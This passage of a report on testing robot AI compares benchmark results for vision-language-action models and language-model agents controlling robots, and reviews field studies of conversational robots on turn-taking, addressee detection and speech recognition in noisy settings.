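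Random guessing among five bands would score about 20%, so 57.4% shows real ability, but the model still put more than two in five videos in the wrong band. The score counts every wrong band equally. Mistaking a job 59% complete for one 61% complete does little harm, but mistaking a half-finished job for a finished one could make the robot stop too early. Even a correct answer may not show whether the robot can stop, because the top band includes both tied and nearly tied rubbish bags.

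ER 2 does much better at moment finding, which is closer to what the robot needs. Whether an error of about a second matters depends on the job. Letting go of a folded towel a second late only slows the robot slightly. If it is filling a glass from a tap that runs at six litres a minute, the same delay adds nearly 100 millilitres, about a third of a typical glass.

Neither score directly measures how often the model notices a failure. Recognising when a knot was tied is different from recognising that it came undone or was never tied. False alarms also matter. Suppose a robot completes 80 of 100 steps and its checker is right 90% of the time for both successes and failures. The checker catches 18 of the 20 failures but also rejects eight successful steps, so nearly a third of its alarms are false. If it wrongly reports that a full glass has not been filled, the robot might pour again.

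ER 2 addresses the problem of waiting. Innovation Post reports that it can plan the next step while the robot carries out the current one, and that it runs four times as fast as competing models. Planning ahead helps most when the next step doesn't depend on how the current one turns out. A robot that must check whether the knot held before lifting the bag still has to wait.

The same model can direct different machines. In one demonstration, it fetched a bag of popcorn by calling the navigation and arm functions of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. In another, it divided a job between an Apollo 2 humanoid and a mobile pair of Franka arms according to what each could physically do. A model that recognises that a job is beyond its robot can decline it instead of failing. Google DeepMind has also introduced a benchmark that tests whether models directing a VLA enforce physical limits,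 judge whether an action is feasible and ask a person when unsure.

### A better language model on the same robot

If better language models bring better robots, replacing a robot's language model with a better one should improve its results even when its body stays the same. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes such a test, using a simulated Unitree G1 and ten household and industrial tasks. Each language model gets five practice episodes per task and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It is then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details.

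The models write code to direct the robot, while a separate controller keeps it balanced. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports nine models' average scores out of 100, with credit for partly finished tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 29.1, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5. Switching to a newer language model from the same company raised the score by 25 to 28 points, with no change to the robot.

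A smaller test with physical arms supports the same conclusion. RoboCurve, a non-profit, had language models direct two robot arms to put a red block in a bowl. Berliner Zeitung, citing another outlet, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts and Claude Fable 5.1 in eight. On a more delicate task, Astra succeeded in only two of 20 attempts.

The simulated tasks show more clearly where the improvement stops. All nine models earned full marks for steering the humanoid through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. GPT-6.2 Astra also did very well at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. It completed 61 of its 100 attempts overall, so if it completed all 40 at these four tasks, it completed only 21 of 60 at the other six.

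None of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 dishwasher trials, they placed a total of five dishes in the rack. Researchers at Artificial Analysis identified grasping as a persistent problem. Without a proper grip, a robot can't put a plate in the rack even if the model directing it has identified the right place.

Planning can sometimes compensate for a weak grasp. In every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without using its fingers. Robots have no such easy alternative for a shirt or a plate in a rack.

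Controlling force is a separate difficulty. In an additional experiment, the researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once. The word "fragile" in a prompt can lead a model to choose a slower or gentler movement, but the robot still needs a hand and controller that regulate pressure.

These failures may be partly due to the simulation, because contact between fingers and objects is hard to simulate accurately. NVIDIA compared simulated and real success rates for 14 policies controlling a YAM arm on 25 tasks and found a correlation of 0.92, according to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей*. That supports using a good simulator to rank policies for an arm with a gripper, but it doesn't show that a simulated three-fingered hand fails as often as a real one. Still, real humanoids have similar trouble. Gemini Robotics 2, for example,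 had low success rates with bags and dustpans.

### Waiting time and control software

Speed is harder to assign to either the language model or the robot. In the simulated test, the humanoid spent only a small fraction of each session moving. A faster language model would shorten the rest, but so would a better connection between the model and the robot. RoboCurve tried the second remedy on physical arms that had to stand three bottles upright. It kept Astra and the permitted number of calls to the model the same, and changed the control software so that Astra could adjust the speed of movements and send several commands at once. Laurente-Ticong gives the results:

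| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median completion time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

If the two sets of controls were equally reliable, a gap this wide in their success rates would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Each set was tried only ten times, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the savings in time and cost are hard to dismiss. Including failed attempts, the original controls cost about $329 per success, roughly 26 times as much as the modified ones.

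Changing the software around Astra helped a great deal without any improvement to Astra itself, so a language model's poor score on a robot may partly reflect poor controls. RoboCurve developed the new tools with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a better language model could also speed up a robot indirectly by helping engineers write its control software. Even with the modified controls, the arms needed four minutes and nearly $13 of computing to do what a person can do in a few seconds.

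## Shared tests run across competing robot models

RoboCurve could credit its gain to the control software because the arms, the bottles and the language model stayed the same. Comparisons between rival developers' robots rarely keep so much constant. Figure tests a humanoid in rented homes, Google DeepMind tests several robot bodies in a laboratory, and each company chooses its own objects, time limits and definition of success. If one reports a 56% success rate and the other 76%, the difference may come from the model, the hand, the room or the scoring.

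Small features of a place can greatly affect how well a robot works. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a walking robot from Fauna Robotics that could handle almost every floor but tripped on a high-friction carpet. Developers also tune robots for particular tasks, so a good result on one task may not predict how well a robot will do on another. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot beat the human record for 100 metres, but the racing robots stopped by running into a barrier.

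A shared test gives every model the same tasks and the same scoring, and usually the same robot. Running one on real hardware is slow because someone has to reset the objects after each attempt. Even with six robots, the start-up Pantograph needed a day and a half to complete 160 trials of two language models. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) surveyed 13 recent papers and found that they typically ran only 10 to 20 trials per condition, and that none gave confidence intervals. Arkhangelskiy calculated that measuring a success rate to within five percentage points takes about 380 trials.

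### Order picking with one robot arm

PhAIL, short for Physical AI Leaderboard, tests models on a common warehouse job, moving items from one bin to another. Positronic Robotics runs it, with Nebius as computing partner and Toloka as data partner. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports that Positronic wanted measures closer to those of commercial automation, such as units per hour, than the success rates academics usually publish.

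In the version launched in spring 2026, an operator puts wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries in one bin, and a Franka arm with a two-jaw gripper has to move them to a second bin. The robot has 30 seconds per item, so an episode with eight items lasts up to four minutes. A scheduler picks the next model at random, and the operator doesn't know which one is running. The operator can stop the robot if it does something unsafe, such as pushing a bin off the table, but can't otherwise intervene.

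None of the four models could do the job without training, so Positronic trained each on the same 13 hours or so of demonstrations, using the standard settings that came with it. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and Hugging Face's small SmolVLA had already learned from other data. ACT, an older and simpler design, learned only from these demonstrations. PhAIL published these results:

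| | Items per hour | Items moved in time | Average time between failures or assists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person working by hand | 1,331 | 100% | – |
| Person teleoperating the arm | 330 | 100% | – |
| π0.5 | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 minutes |
| GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 minutes |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 minutes |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 minutes |

In the table's two human rows, people worked four times as slowly when controlling the robot arm remotely as with their own hands, so the hardware and remote control account for a good part of the gap between robots and people. But the best model was five times slower than a person using the same arm and gripper, which the hardware can't explain.

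Small changes to the layout also made a large difference. GR00T's completion rate fell by 22 percentage points when one bin blocked the external camera's view of the other. According to PhAIL, π0.5 coped with the blocked view much better. The two models are less than one point apart in the table, so a test run only with the blocked view would have made π0.5 look clearly better. All the models also did worse with the source bin on the right, probably because the arm had to reach further.

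The company found that the robots did best with the objects they had the most training data for. Wooden spoons had 340 minutes of demonstrations and an average completion rate of 50.3%, while batteries had 134 minutes and 27.3%. The company reports a correlation of 0.96 between training time and items per hour. However, that correlation is based on four kinds of object, and spoons may simply be easier to pick up than batteries.

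### Speed and reliability can rank robots differently

Arkhangelskiy's analysis of the trials starts from F(t), the probability that the robot has moved an item within t seconds. If the robot loses some items for good, the curve levels off below 1. The average time per item, counting any item that takes longer than 240 seconds as 240, is the area above the curve:

average time = ∫₀²⁴⁰ (1 − F(t)) dt

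This came to 10.5 seconds for teleoperators, about 77 seconds for both GR00T and π0.5, 101 seconds for ACT and 166 seconds for SmolVLA.

Suppose one robot moves 90% of items in 10 seconds each and drops the rest on the floor, while another takes 30 seconds per item but never drops anything. If each drop counts as 240 seconds, the fast robot averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 240, or 33 seconds, so the slow one narrowly wins. Yet the fast robot would win easily on the number of items moved in the first 15 seconds. Which robot is better depends on how serious a dropped item is.

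The ranking of the real models also changed with the measure used. GR00T moved the largest share of items within 30 seconds (51%). π0.5 scored highest when Arkhangelskiy divided the teleoperators' average time for each object by the model's (13.8%). ACT had the highest chance of moving an item faster than a teleoperator would (13.4%) because it had more quick successes, though it did worse over longer periods.

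To test whether two models differ at all, Arkhangelskiy compares their whole curves and takes the largest vertical gap between them:

D = maxₜ | F₁(t) − F₂(t) |

Averaged over the four kinds of object, this measure could usually separate ACT from GR00T with 25 episodes per object and ACT from π0.5 with 30, but it couldn't separate π0.5 from GR00T. Detecting a five-point difference in success rates, by contrast, would take 600 to 1,500 paired trials. The measure's advantage depends on the shape of these particular curves. A large gap shows only that two robots differ, so a buyer still has to decide whether speed or reliability matters more.

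By November 2026, the PhAIL leaderboard listed both reliability and successes per minute, and its best model was faster than the teleoperators. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures, assuming that reliability means the share of attempts that succeed.

| | Reliability | Successes per minute | Time per attempt | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teleoperation | 94.7% | 1.83 | 31 seconds | 6 |
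| Best robot model | 71.2% | 3.08 | 14 seconds | 75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.1% | 0.45 | 85 seconds | 15 |

More than a quarter of the best model's attempts failed, but it still scored higher for speed than the teleoperators because it made more than twice as many attempts per minute. Teleoperators have to judge distances through cameras and tend to move cautiously, which slows them down but prevents mistakes. The speed score also counts only the seconds spent on a failed attempt. If each failure stopped work for more than about 38 seconds while someone cleared it, the teleoperators would be faster overall.

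GPT-6 Astra was nearly as reliable as the best robot model but about seven times slower. That fits the long waits between decisions in other trials of language models on robots.

These figures probably can't be compared with those from the spring. Teleoperators moved 330 items an hour then, but only 110 an hour (1.83 a minute) in the new results. People are unlikely to have become three times slower, so the task or the counting must have changed. The change in the best model's figure from 64 items an hour to 185 therefore doesn't show that its speed tripled. Beating a teleoperator also doesn't mean beating a worker, since people in the spring trials were four times faster by hand than by teleoperation.

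### Ratings from head-to-head trials

RoboArena covers more varied work than PhAIL, which gets its precision by repeating one job. Developers submit policies, and evaluators compare two at a time on tasks the evaluators choose. The organisers use the results of many such comparisons to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess.

Around June 2026, according to Channel 24's *Битва за физический интеллект*, a Ukrainian news report, the Chinese start-up Spirit AI took first place with Spirit v1.6, rated 1,924. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy had 1,881 and its DreamZero had 1,763. On the usual chess scale, the expected share of wins for the higher-rated policy is

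1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference in ratings. A lead of 43 points then means winning about 56% of contests, and Spirit's lead of 161 points over DreamZero means about 72%. The change at the top of the table, which Channel 24 presents as a Chinese victory over NVIDIA, was therefore a narrow one. Ratings of this kind also give no idea of how often either robot finishes the job. A policy that fails nine times in ten can have a high rating if its rivals fail more.

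RoboChallenge instead measures success rates on 30 real-robot tasks, such as placing objects and using tools. In January 2026, an earlier Spirit model led with 50.33%, the only score above 50%, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026). It beat several models, including π0.5. Qiu Jiefan, a robotics academic at Zhejiang University of Technology, welcomed the result but said the technology wasn't ready for large-scale deployment.

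In both of these tests, developers submit a policy, or remote access to one, and wait for someone else to run the trials. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that any laboratory can build for about $1,050. It uses a small SO-101 arm inside a photographer's light box, which keeps the lighting constant. The tester lays a reference picture over the live video and moves the cameras and objects until the two images match. Someone who had never seen the equipment assembled it within an hour, and the researchers report consistent results from separately built copies.

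The ten tasks include folding a towel, opening a toy oven and wiping a whiteboard. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs, including π0 and π0.5, on 500 demonstrations, and trained three simpler policies on the same data. They tested each policy on 50 scenes that resembled the training data and 40 that didn't. For example, a robot trained to put bread on a red or blue plate had to put it on a yellow one.

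Three of the tasks require memory. The robot practises pressing a button once or three times, then must press it two, four or five times in the test. The scene looks the same at each press, so a policy that sees only the current image can't tell the second press from the fourth, even with more demonstrations.

Each policy tries each of a task's five familiar scenes only once, so a single lucky grasp raises its score on them by 20 points. The test is therefore better at showing which kinds of task a policy can't do than at ranking two good policies.

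### From LIBERO to RoboLab

Testers can run thousands of trials in simulation without breaking anything. For several years the standard simulated test was LIBERO, published in 2023, but the best models now complete about 97% of its tasks, which leaves little room to tell them apart. High scores are also weak evidence of how a model will handle new situations. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often fine-tune a model on LIBERO demonstrations and then test it in nearly identical scenes. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* describes such a model as having memorised the setup. In an extreme case, the two VLAs mentioned earlier fell from above 90% to zero when testers moved the objects slightly.

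The same model families score far lower on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens where an arm has to open drawers and doors, turn taps and press buttons as well as pick things up. GINIGEN-AI's *RoboCasa Kitchen Leaderboard*, a community list covering 24 of these tasks, notes that RoboCasa has no official leaderboard. Small gaps between different developers' scores therefore deserve little weight.

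Yang and colleagues built RoboLab to remove the overlap between training and testing. The policies in their study had learned only from DROID's recordings of real robots, and met the simulator for the first time in the test. RoboLab-120 has 120 pick-and-place tasks, with instructions such as putting an apple and an orange on a plate and then a banana in a bowl. Its difficulty score is

difficulty = number of subtasks + weight of the hardest skill

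The weight is 0 for recognising an object, 1 for spatial relations, 2 for procedures such as stacking, and 3 for rotating an object. A task counts as complex if its weights add up to 5 or more.

π0.5 did best of the five policies in the original study, with 28.0%. It succeeded in 65.7% of trials on tasks that involved counting but in only 10.0% of those that depended on an object's affordances, meaning the uses that its shape allows. The top score then rose very quickly. On 22 September 2026, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) announced a record for an open world-action model with 7 billion parameters, and its entry on the leaderboard is 42.9%. By mid-November, the leader had twice that. These are selected entries from the table that NVIDIA maintains:

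| System | Type | All tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Language-model agent | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | Language-model agent | 57.1% | 50.6% |
| Lakeside | World model | 51.0% | 42.4% |
| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| Praxis-1 | World-action model | 46.2% | 40.0% |
| FLUX 3 Action | World-action model | 42.9% | 28.2% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| DreamZero | World-action model | 25.7% | 14.1% |
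| GR00T N1.6 | VLA | 7.2% | 0.0% |

Every system had at least 1,200 trials, so chance explains little of the difference in scores. AMP1 fails less than a third as often as Lakeside, and it loses only a few points on complex tasks, where the VLAs lose a third to a half of their score or more. This is consistent with NVIDIA's toy-assembly trials, where a planning agent improved results. But an agent doesn't guarantee a good score. VoLo, which combines an agent with a VLA, scored 28.2%, almost the same as π0.5.

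The 86% also applies to fairly easy movements, since all 120 tasks consist of picking things up and putting them down with a two-jaw gripper. RoboDojo, a simulated test from the University of Hong Kong, the University of California, Berkeley, Tsinghua University and others, has 42 tasks of different kinds. Understanding Robots reports that GPT-6 Astra did very well there at tasks that mainly need knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and poorly at precise ones, such as inserting tubes into a rack. Specialised robot models showed the opposite pattern. Astra briefly led the table because enough of the tasks depended mainly on knowledge, and adding a few precise tasks could have put another model first. The organisers have since listed agents separately.

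### Cluttered rooms and hidden objects

Most of these tests put the target in plain view. In October 2026, *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies on targets that other objects surround, cover or enclose. The policies were π0, its faster-training variant π0-FAST, π0.5, DreamZero and MolmoAct2, a VLA from the Allen Institute for AI. None had been trained on the tasks. The tests used more than 1,000 simulated indoor scenes, and each task had 500 or 1,000 different set-ups.

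| What the robot had to do | Best success rate | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lift an object by a suitable part, such as a hot pan by its handle | 26.6% | DreamZero |
| Lift an object surrounded by others | 18.0% | DreamZero |
| Pack objects when something covers them | 14.2% | π0.5 |
| Lift an object from under a cover | 14.0% | MolmoAct2 |
| Pack objects surrounded by others | 12.1% | π0.5 |
| Lift the mug that hides a ball | 0.3% | π0.5 and DreamZero |
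| Stack two to four blocks by size | 0.2% | π0.5, π0-FAST and MolmoAct2 |
| Lift an object from inside a container, such as a drawer | 0% | None |

Success rates fell by more than half when five or more other objects were near the target, compared with a clear surface. Guru and colleagues examined 200 scenes in detail and found that nearly all of the drop came from robots reaching for the wrong object. The arms moved about as well as on a clear surface, so the main problem was probably recognising the target.

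More precise wording helped little, though users tend to assume that a clearer request will fix a misunderstanding. Even when the instruction was highly specific, robots gripped the right part of an object only about half the time.

The ball task borrows from the psychologist Jean Piaget's studies of young children. A ball sits on a table beneath one of two hanging upside-down mugs, which then drop and hide it. Guru and colleagues attribute the failures to the policies' inability to use earlier observations, but that can't be the whole explanation. A robot that lifted a mug at random would find the ball half the time, so a success rate of 0.3% suggests that the robots hardly ever managed to lift one.

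The zero scores on container tasks are also hard to interpret, because they don't show which step failed. To get an object out of a drawer, a robot has to infer that the object is inside, open the drawer and reach in. The researchers think such situations may lie outside what the policies had learned. All five policies had trained on DROID, where hidden objects are rare, and their failures were very similar despite their different designs. Training data with more drawers and clutter might therefore help more than another change of architecture.

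The researchers kept only scenes that a planning program with full knowledge of their contents could solve, so all the tasks were physically possible. A more realistic comparison is TiPToP, a planner that uses a vision-language model to interpret the images. It did nearly twice as well as the best policy at lifting surrounded objects, but it also got much worse as the clutter increased.

Guru and colleagues also had four vision-language models judge videos of the attempts, including Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a predecessor of ER 2. The models had trouble telling successes from the various kinds of failure. An agent that relies on such a model to decide when to retry would sometimes move on after a failed grasp in the cluttered scenes where grasps fail most.

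### How well simulation predicts real performance

Simulated tests are much more useful if they rank robots in the same order as real-world tests. NVIDIA reports that RoboLab's rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's real-world ratings. For example, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy beats DreamZero on both. Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* describes a different kind of simulator, a model trained on video that predicts what the robot's cameras would show next. Runway compared eight policies on RoboArena tasks, using more than 16,000 human evaluations, and reports that its simulator also preserves their real-world order.

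Neither company claims to predict actual success rates. Runway describes that as future work, and its study covers only tabletop tasks with one type of arm. A simulator in which every robot succeeds half as often as in reality would still rank the robots correctly. A laboratory could rely on that ranking to choose between two policies, but a buyer could not use it to learn whether a robot will fail once a day or once an hour.

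The same model can also score very differently in two simulators. π0.5 succeeded in 35% of trials involving stacking in RoboLab but in 0.2% of stacking trials in MolmoSpaces-CommonSense. The tasks have different rules and run on different physics software, so both figures may be correct, but neither is π0.5's general success rate at stacking.

Rankings can also change when developers train their models on the task. GR00T N1.6 matched π0.5 at PhAIL's order picking after both had learned from the same demonstrations. On RoboLab, where neither had trained on the tasks, it scored about a quarter as much as π0.5. A test like PhAIL is therefore more useful to a company that plans to fine-tune a robot for one job, while RoboLab is more useful to someone who wants a robot to follow instructions without further training.

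AMP1 also might not keep its lead on real hardware. A correlation found among learned policies may not hold for an agent that works differently, and a simulator may give AMP1 cleaner depth measurements than a real camera would. NVIDIA has paused submissions while it revises the process.

### Why the scores are lower than developers' own

π0.5 appears in so many of these tests that its results show how much depends on the conditions:

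| Test | Setting | Practice on the task | π0.5's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence's own trial: moving named objects into a drawer | Real rooms, unfamiliar objects | Similar movements | 94% of subtasks |
| PhAIL, spring 2026 | Real arm, familiar objects | About 13 hours | 48.5% of items within the time limit |
| RoboLab-120 | Simulation | None | 28.0% of trials |
| MolmoSpaces-CommonSense: lifting a surrounded object | Simulation, cluttered | None | 14.1% of trials |
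| MolmoSpaces-CommonSense: lifting an object from a container | Simulation, hidden target | None | 0% of trials |

Part of the fall comes from the scoring, since the 94% includes credit for unfinished jobs. The robots also differ, because Physical Intelligence tested its own mobile robots, while the simulated tests used a version of the model adapted to a Franka arm. The remaining differences mostly favour the developer, which picks tasks that suit its robot and knows how to get the best from its own model. Positronic deliberately used default training settings for every model, and Arkhangelskiy acknowledges that tuning each one carefully could change the ranking.

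Outside tests don't always give lower success rates than developers' own tests. In Physical Intelligence's own tests on the Robot Olympics tasks, a model newer than π0.5 averaged 52% success. That is close to π0.5's rate at PhAIL, though the Robot Olympics tasks were much more varied.

Independent testers have also kept using an older model, π0.5, which came out in April 2025, because Physical Intelligence released it openly. They can't download most of its successors. RoboLab's leaderboard of 21 systems doesn't include π0.7, Helix 2.5, Gemini Robotics 2.5 or GR00T 2, even though NVIDIA both develops GR00T 2 and runs RoboLab. Understanding Robots lists other American models known mainly from their makers' videos and blog posts, including Generalist's GEN-1.5, Dyna's DYNA-2 and Skild's S1, as well as the robots of Figure and 1X. The low scores in this section are therefore weak evidence about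 the best robots of late 2026, but they do show that models whose videos looked impressive at the time still had these failures.

A company could have a model tested without publishing it. PhAIL accepts submissions, and RoboChallenge lets developers keep the model on their own computers and send only its commands to the test robot. That would work for a model that can control an ordinary robot arm, but Figure builds its models around its own humanoid, so an independent test would probably require Figure to lend out the robot.

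## Talking, listening and working with people

In the shared tests, a robot receives its instruction as a line of text, so it doesn't have to work out who is asking or whether they have finished. In a shop or a hospital, it has to pick one voice out of the noise, tell whether the person is talking to it, wait for the end of the sentence and match the words to something in the room. In most conversational robots, one program turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads the reply aloud. Language models have made the middle step much easier, but they can't answer a question that the first program missed.

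Most of the field evidence comes from social robots, which are designed mainly for conversation and often can't pick anything up. Robots that fold towels or pack orders rarely have to hold a conversation.

### Hearing a voice in a crowd

*Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka. The robots shared an echoing pavilion with other exhibits, and heavy rain sometimes added to the noise. Over six days ERICA, an android with a realistic face, had 513 conversations with single visitors or pairs. ERICA chatted with each visitor for about a minute, nodding and asking short questions, and then, if there were two, led a discussion between them.

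A cheap array of four microphones stood between the visitors. Software turned its overlapping recordings into separate channels, each focused in one direction, so that ERICA could process both visitors' speech at once. Teleco, a small wheeled robot, carried the same kind of array on its head, so its listening directions shifted whenever the head turned. The researchers therefore tracked the visitor with a camera and defined a wedge 60 degrees wide and two metres deep around each listening direction. The software used the channel whose wedge contained the visitor.

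In a laboratory test with one person speaking from about a metre away, Teleco's speech recogniser had a character error rate of 6.7% in quiet conditions and 7.2% in simulated noise. A hand-held microphone gave 7.9%. The researchers collected no data at the Expo, for privacy reasons, so they have no error rate for real crowds. They report that the system recognised most conversational speech there but missed some quiet voices. Conversations stalled when some visitors turned to talk to a second Teleco, whose microphones were not in use.

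A speech recogniser that makes few errors with one Japanese speaker may do worse with other speakers or languages. Kian, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises*, tried seven open-source recognisers for a robot that would talk with American university students. All seven did poorly across the students' range of English accents, so the researchers had the students type instead. The robot's language model, GPT-3.5, is several generations old, and newer speech recognisers may cope better.

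### Who is talking to whom

A robot with two people in front of it also has to distinguish requests made to it from remarks they make to each other. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4o read three-person conversations and named the addressee correctly 80.9% of the time. This was only slightly better than always giving the most common answer, which would have scored 80.6%.

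It is often unclear from words alone who is being addressed, since "Could you hold this?" can be meant for anyone. People usually make it clear by turning their head or looking at someone, but even that cue can mislead. *ELLA* (2026), which describes a language-learning robot for young children, reports that when the robot asked a question, children often gave their answer to a parent or researcher.

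The robot also has to choose whom to address. In *Fast Multi-Party Open-Ended Conversation with a Social Robot* (2025), GPT-3.5 chose correctly about 79% of the time in group discussions, and almost every time when participants held separate conversations with the robot. Most errors came from replies meant for two people at once, because the robot couldn't use its gaze and posture to show that it was addressing both.

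ERICA talked to visitors in turn, so it mostly avoided having to work out who was being addressed. Lala and colleagues concede that their system is therefore not truly multi-party, and they expect that a robot will need vision as well as language to identify the addressee. *Understanding LLM Intervention Explanations in Multi-Party Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a more ambitious setup with three people and two robots around a table. At each turn, a language model chooses whether to intervene, which robot should speak and whom it should address.

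### When to reply

The simplest way to detect the end of a sentence is to wait for a fixed silence, often half a second or a second. A short wait makes the robot interrupt people who pause to think, and a long one delays every reply.

In *A Noise-Robust Turn-Taking System for Real-World Dialogue Robots*, Inoue, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the end of a turn instead. Their model processes the sound of the voice, without waiting for a transcript, and estimates who will be speaking over the next two seconds. It divides that time into four intervals, in each of which either speaker can be talking or silent, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible patterns. The model assigns a probability to every pattern ten times a second, and the robot uses the probabilities for the next 0.6 seconds to predict whether the person is about to stop talking.

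The researchers tested the model in a Japanese shopping mall in February 2025, on a 30-centimetre humanoid that gave directions. With the first system, which used Google's cloud speech recogniser, the robot took an average of 2.14 seconds to reply without the prediction model and 1.15 seconds with it. The model's confidence was high enough for its prediction to be used in only about half of the replies, and those took 0.71 seconds. Visitors also answered the robot slightly faster, in 2.35 seconds instead of 2.61.

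Visitors rated the faster robot higher for smoothness, ease of use and meeting expectations, but the evidence is weak. Only 15 people rated each system, and none of the three differences would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for asking 15 questions. The two systems also ran on different days. The faster replies had no clear effect on how often visitors rephrased a request (0.55 times per conversation with the faster robot, 0.65 with the slower one) or spoke at the same time as the robot (0.34 against 0.35). With the faster robot, 14% of visitors walked away midway, compared with 11% with the slower one. Those percentages fit 10 of 71 visitors and 4 of 37, a difference that chance could easily produce.

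A robot that knows when to speak also needs to have a reply ready. In *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation in a Real-World Dialogue Robot* (Okafuji, Inoue and Ohira, 2026), a mall robot prepared a short opening phrase before the visitor finished speaking. If a visitor says "McDonald's would be nice", the destination is clear after the first word. The robot can get "The burger shop, ..." ready, say it when the visitor stops, and compose the directions while saying it. To limit the damage from a wrong guess, the phrase could be at most ten Japanese characters long and couldn't state any facts.

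Over three days in January 2026, the researchers compared this method with a stock opening phrase, such as "I see", and with no opening phrase. The last column below is the sum of the two average silences.

| | Silence before the robot speaks | Silence between opening phrase and answer | Total silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opening phrase (205 replies) | 2.45 seconds | – | 2.45 seconds |
| Stock phrase (188 replies) | 0.94 seconds | 0.74 seconds | 1.68 seconds |
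| Phrase based on the request (251 replies) | 1.15 seconds | 0.43 seconds | 1.58 seconds |

If the stock phrase lasted more than about 0.8 seconds, the visitor waited at least as long for the actual directions as without it, so the opening phrases mainly broke up the wait. Thirty people per condition filled in a questionnaire, and their ratings did not differ significantly between conditions.

The early guesses also caused mistakes. The researchers judged that 20 of the 251 prepared phrases disrupted the conversation, usually because they were cut short or too vague. When one visitor asked where UNIQLO was, the robot replied, "Are you looking for something?" Conversations averaged just over three replies, so if failures were independent, about a quarter of conversations would have contained one.

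Both mall studies understate the wait visitors felt, because they leave out the time the speech recogniser took to produce text. Even so, a wait of one or two seconds is tolerable for many purposes, but when ELLA's first version took about ten seconds to answer, children talked over it, missed their turns and lost interest. Its developers changed how the robot detected the end of a turn and let it start speaking before the whole reply had been converted to audio.

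van 't Klooster, Capasso and colleagues (2026), in *A GPT-reinforced social robot for patient communication*, met the same complaint when they prepared a robot for a Dutch hospital. They had it say "I will think about it", replaced its Wi-Fi with a cable and switched to a faster version of GPT. By their account, that solved the problem. Robots that do physical work may not escape it so easily. The seven-second waits of NVIDIA's waste-sorting robot, for example, are long enough for a person to wonder whether it has heard.

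### Finding the right object, or asking

Someone working beside a robot is more likely to say "put that one over there" than to name the object and the place. The robot then has to combine the words with the direction of the person's arm and the objects in view. If it misjudges that direction by ten degrees, it will be off by about 35 centimetres at a distance of two metres, and on a crowded table it could pick up the wrong mug.

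Developers' tests cover the words better than the gesture. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 followed indirect descriptions better than its predecessors, but the policies that Guru and colleagues tested in cluttered scenes often reached for the wrong object even when the instruction was very specific. In such cases the robot could ask. Whether it should depends on the stakes, and a simple rule is to ask if

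(1 − p) × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

where p is the probability that the robot has understood correctly. If fetching the wrong mug wastes a minute and a question takes six seconds, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. If the object is medicine, it should ask even when it is 99% sure. The rule fails if the robot is confident and wrong, so developers need to check how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark covers part of this, since it tests whether an unsure robot asks for help, as IT Brief UK reports.

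The question must also be useful. The UNIQLO customer would have to start again if the robot asked "Are you looking for something?", but could answer "The shop on the second floor?" with just a yes or no.

A person's reaction may reveal a mistake that a robot hasn't detected. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025) provides nearly 16 hours of recordings of 42 people talking with a robot or voice assistant. The task is to detect the system's errors, such as interrupting or failing to respond, from the person's face, head movements and speech. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) studies reactions in a public space, where a coffee-serving robot makes deliberate errors, at most one per cup, in front of paying customers. The developers turned off the robot's conversation feature for the study, so it couldn't answer spoken complaints.

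Researchers often stage these failures. In *Calling for Backup* (2026), an operator controlled a robot that interrupted children or failed to understand them. This design can show how children respond to the failures, but not how often an autonomous robot would fail in these ways.

### Gaze, gesture and warning of a movement

Social robots use fairly simple rules for gaze. The mall robot in Inoue and colleagues' study looked at the nearest person to encourage them to talk. At the Expo, both Telecos turned towards whoever was speaking. One of them also marked the start and end of its speaking turn by rolling forward to comment and then returning to its place.

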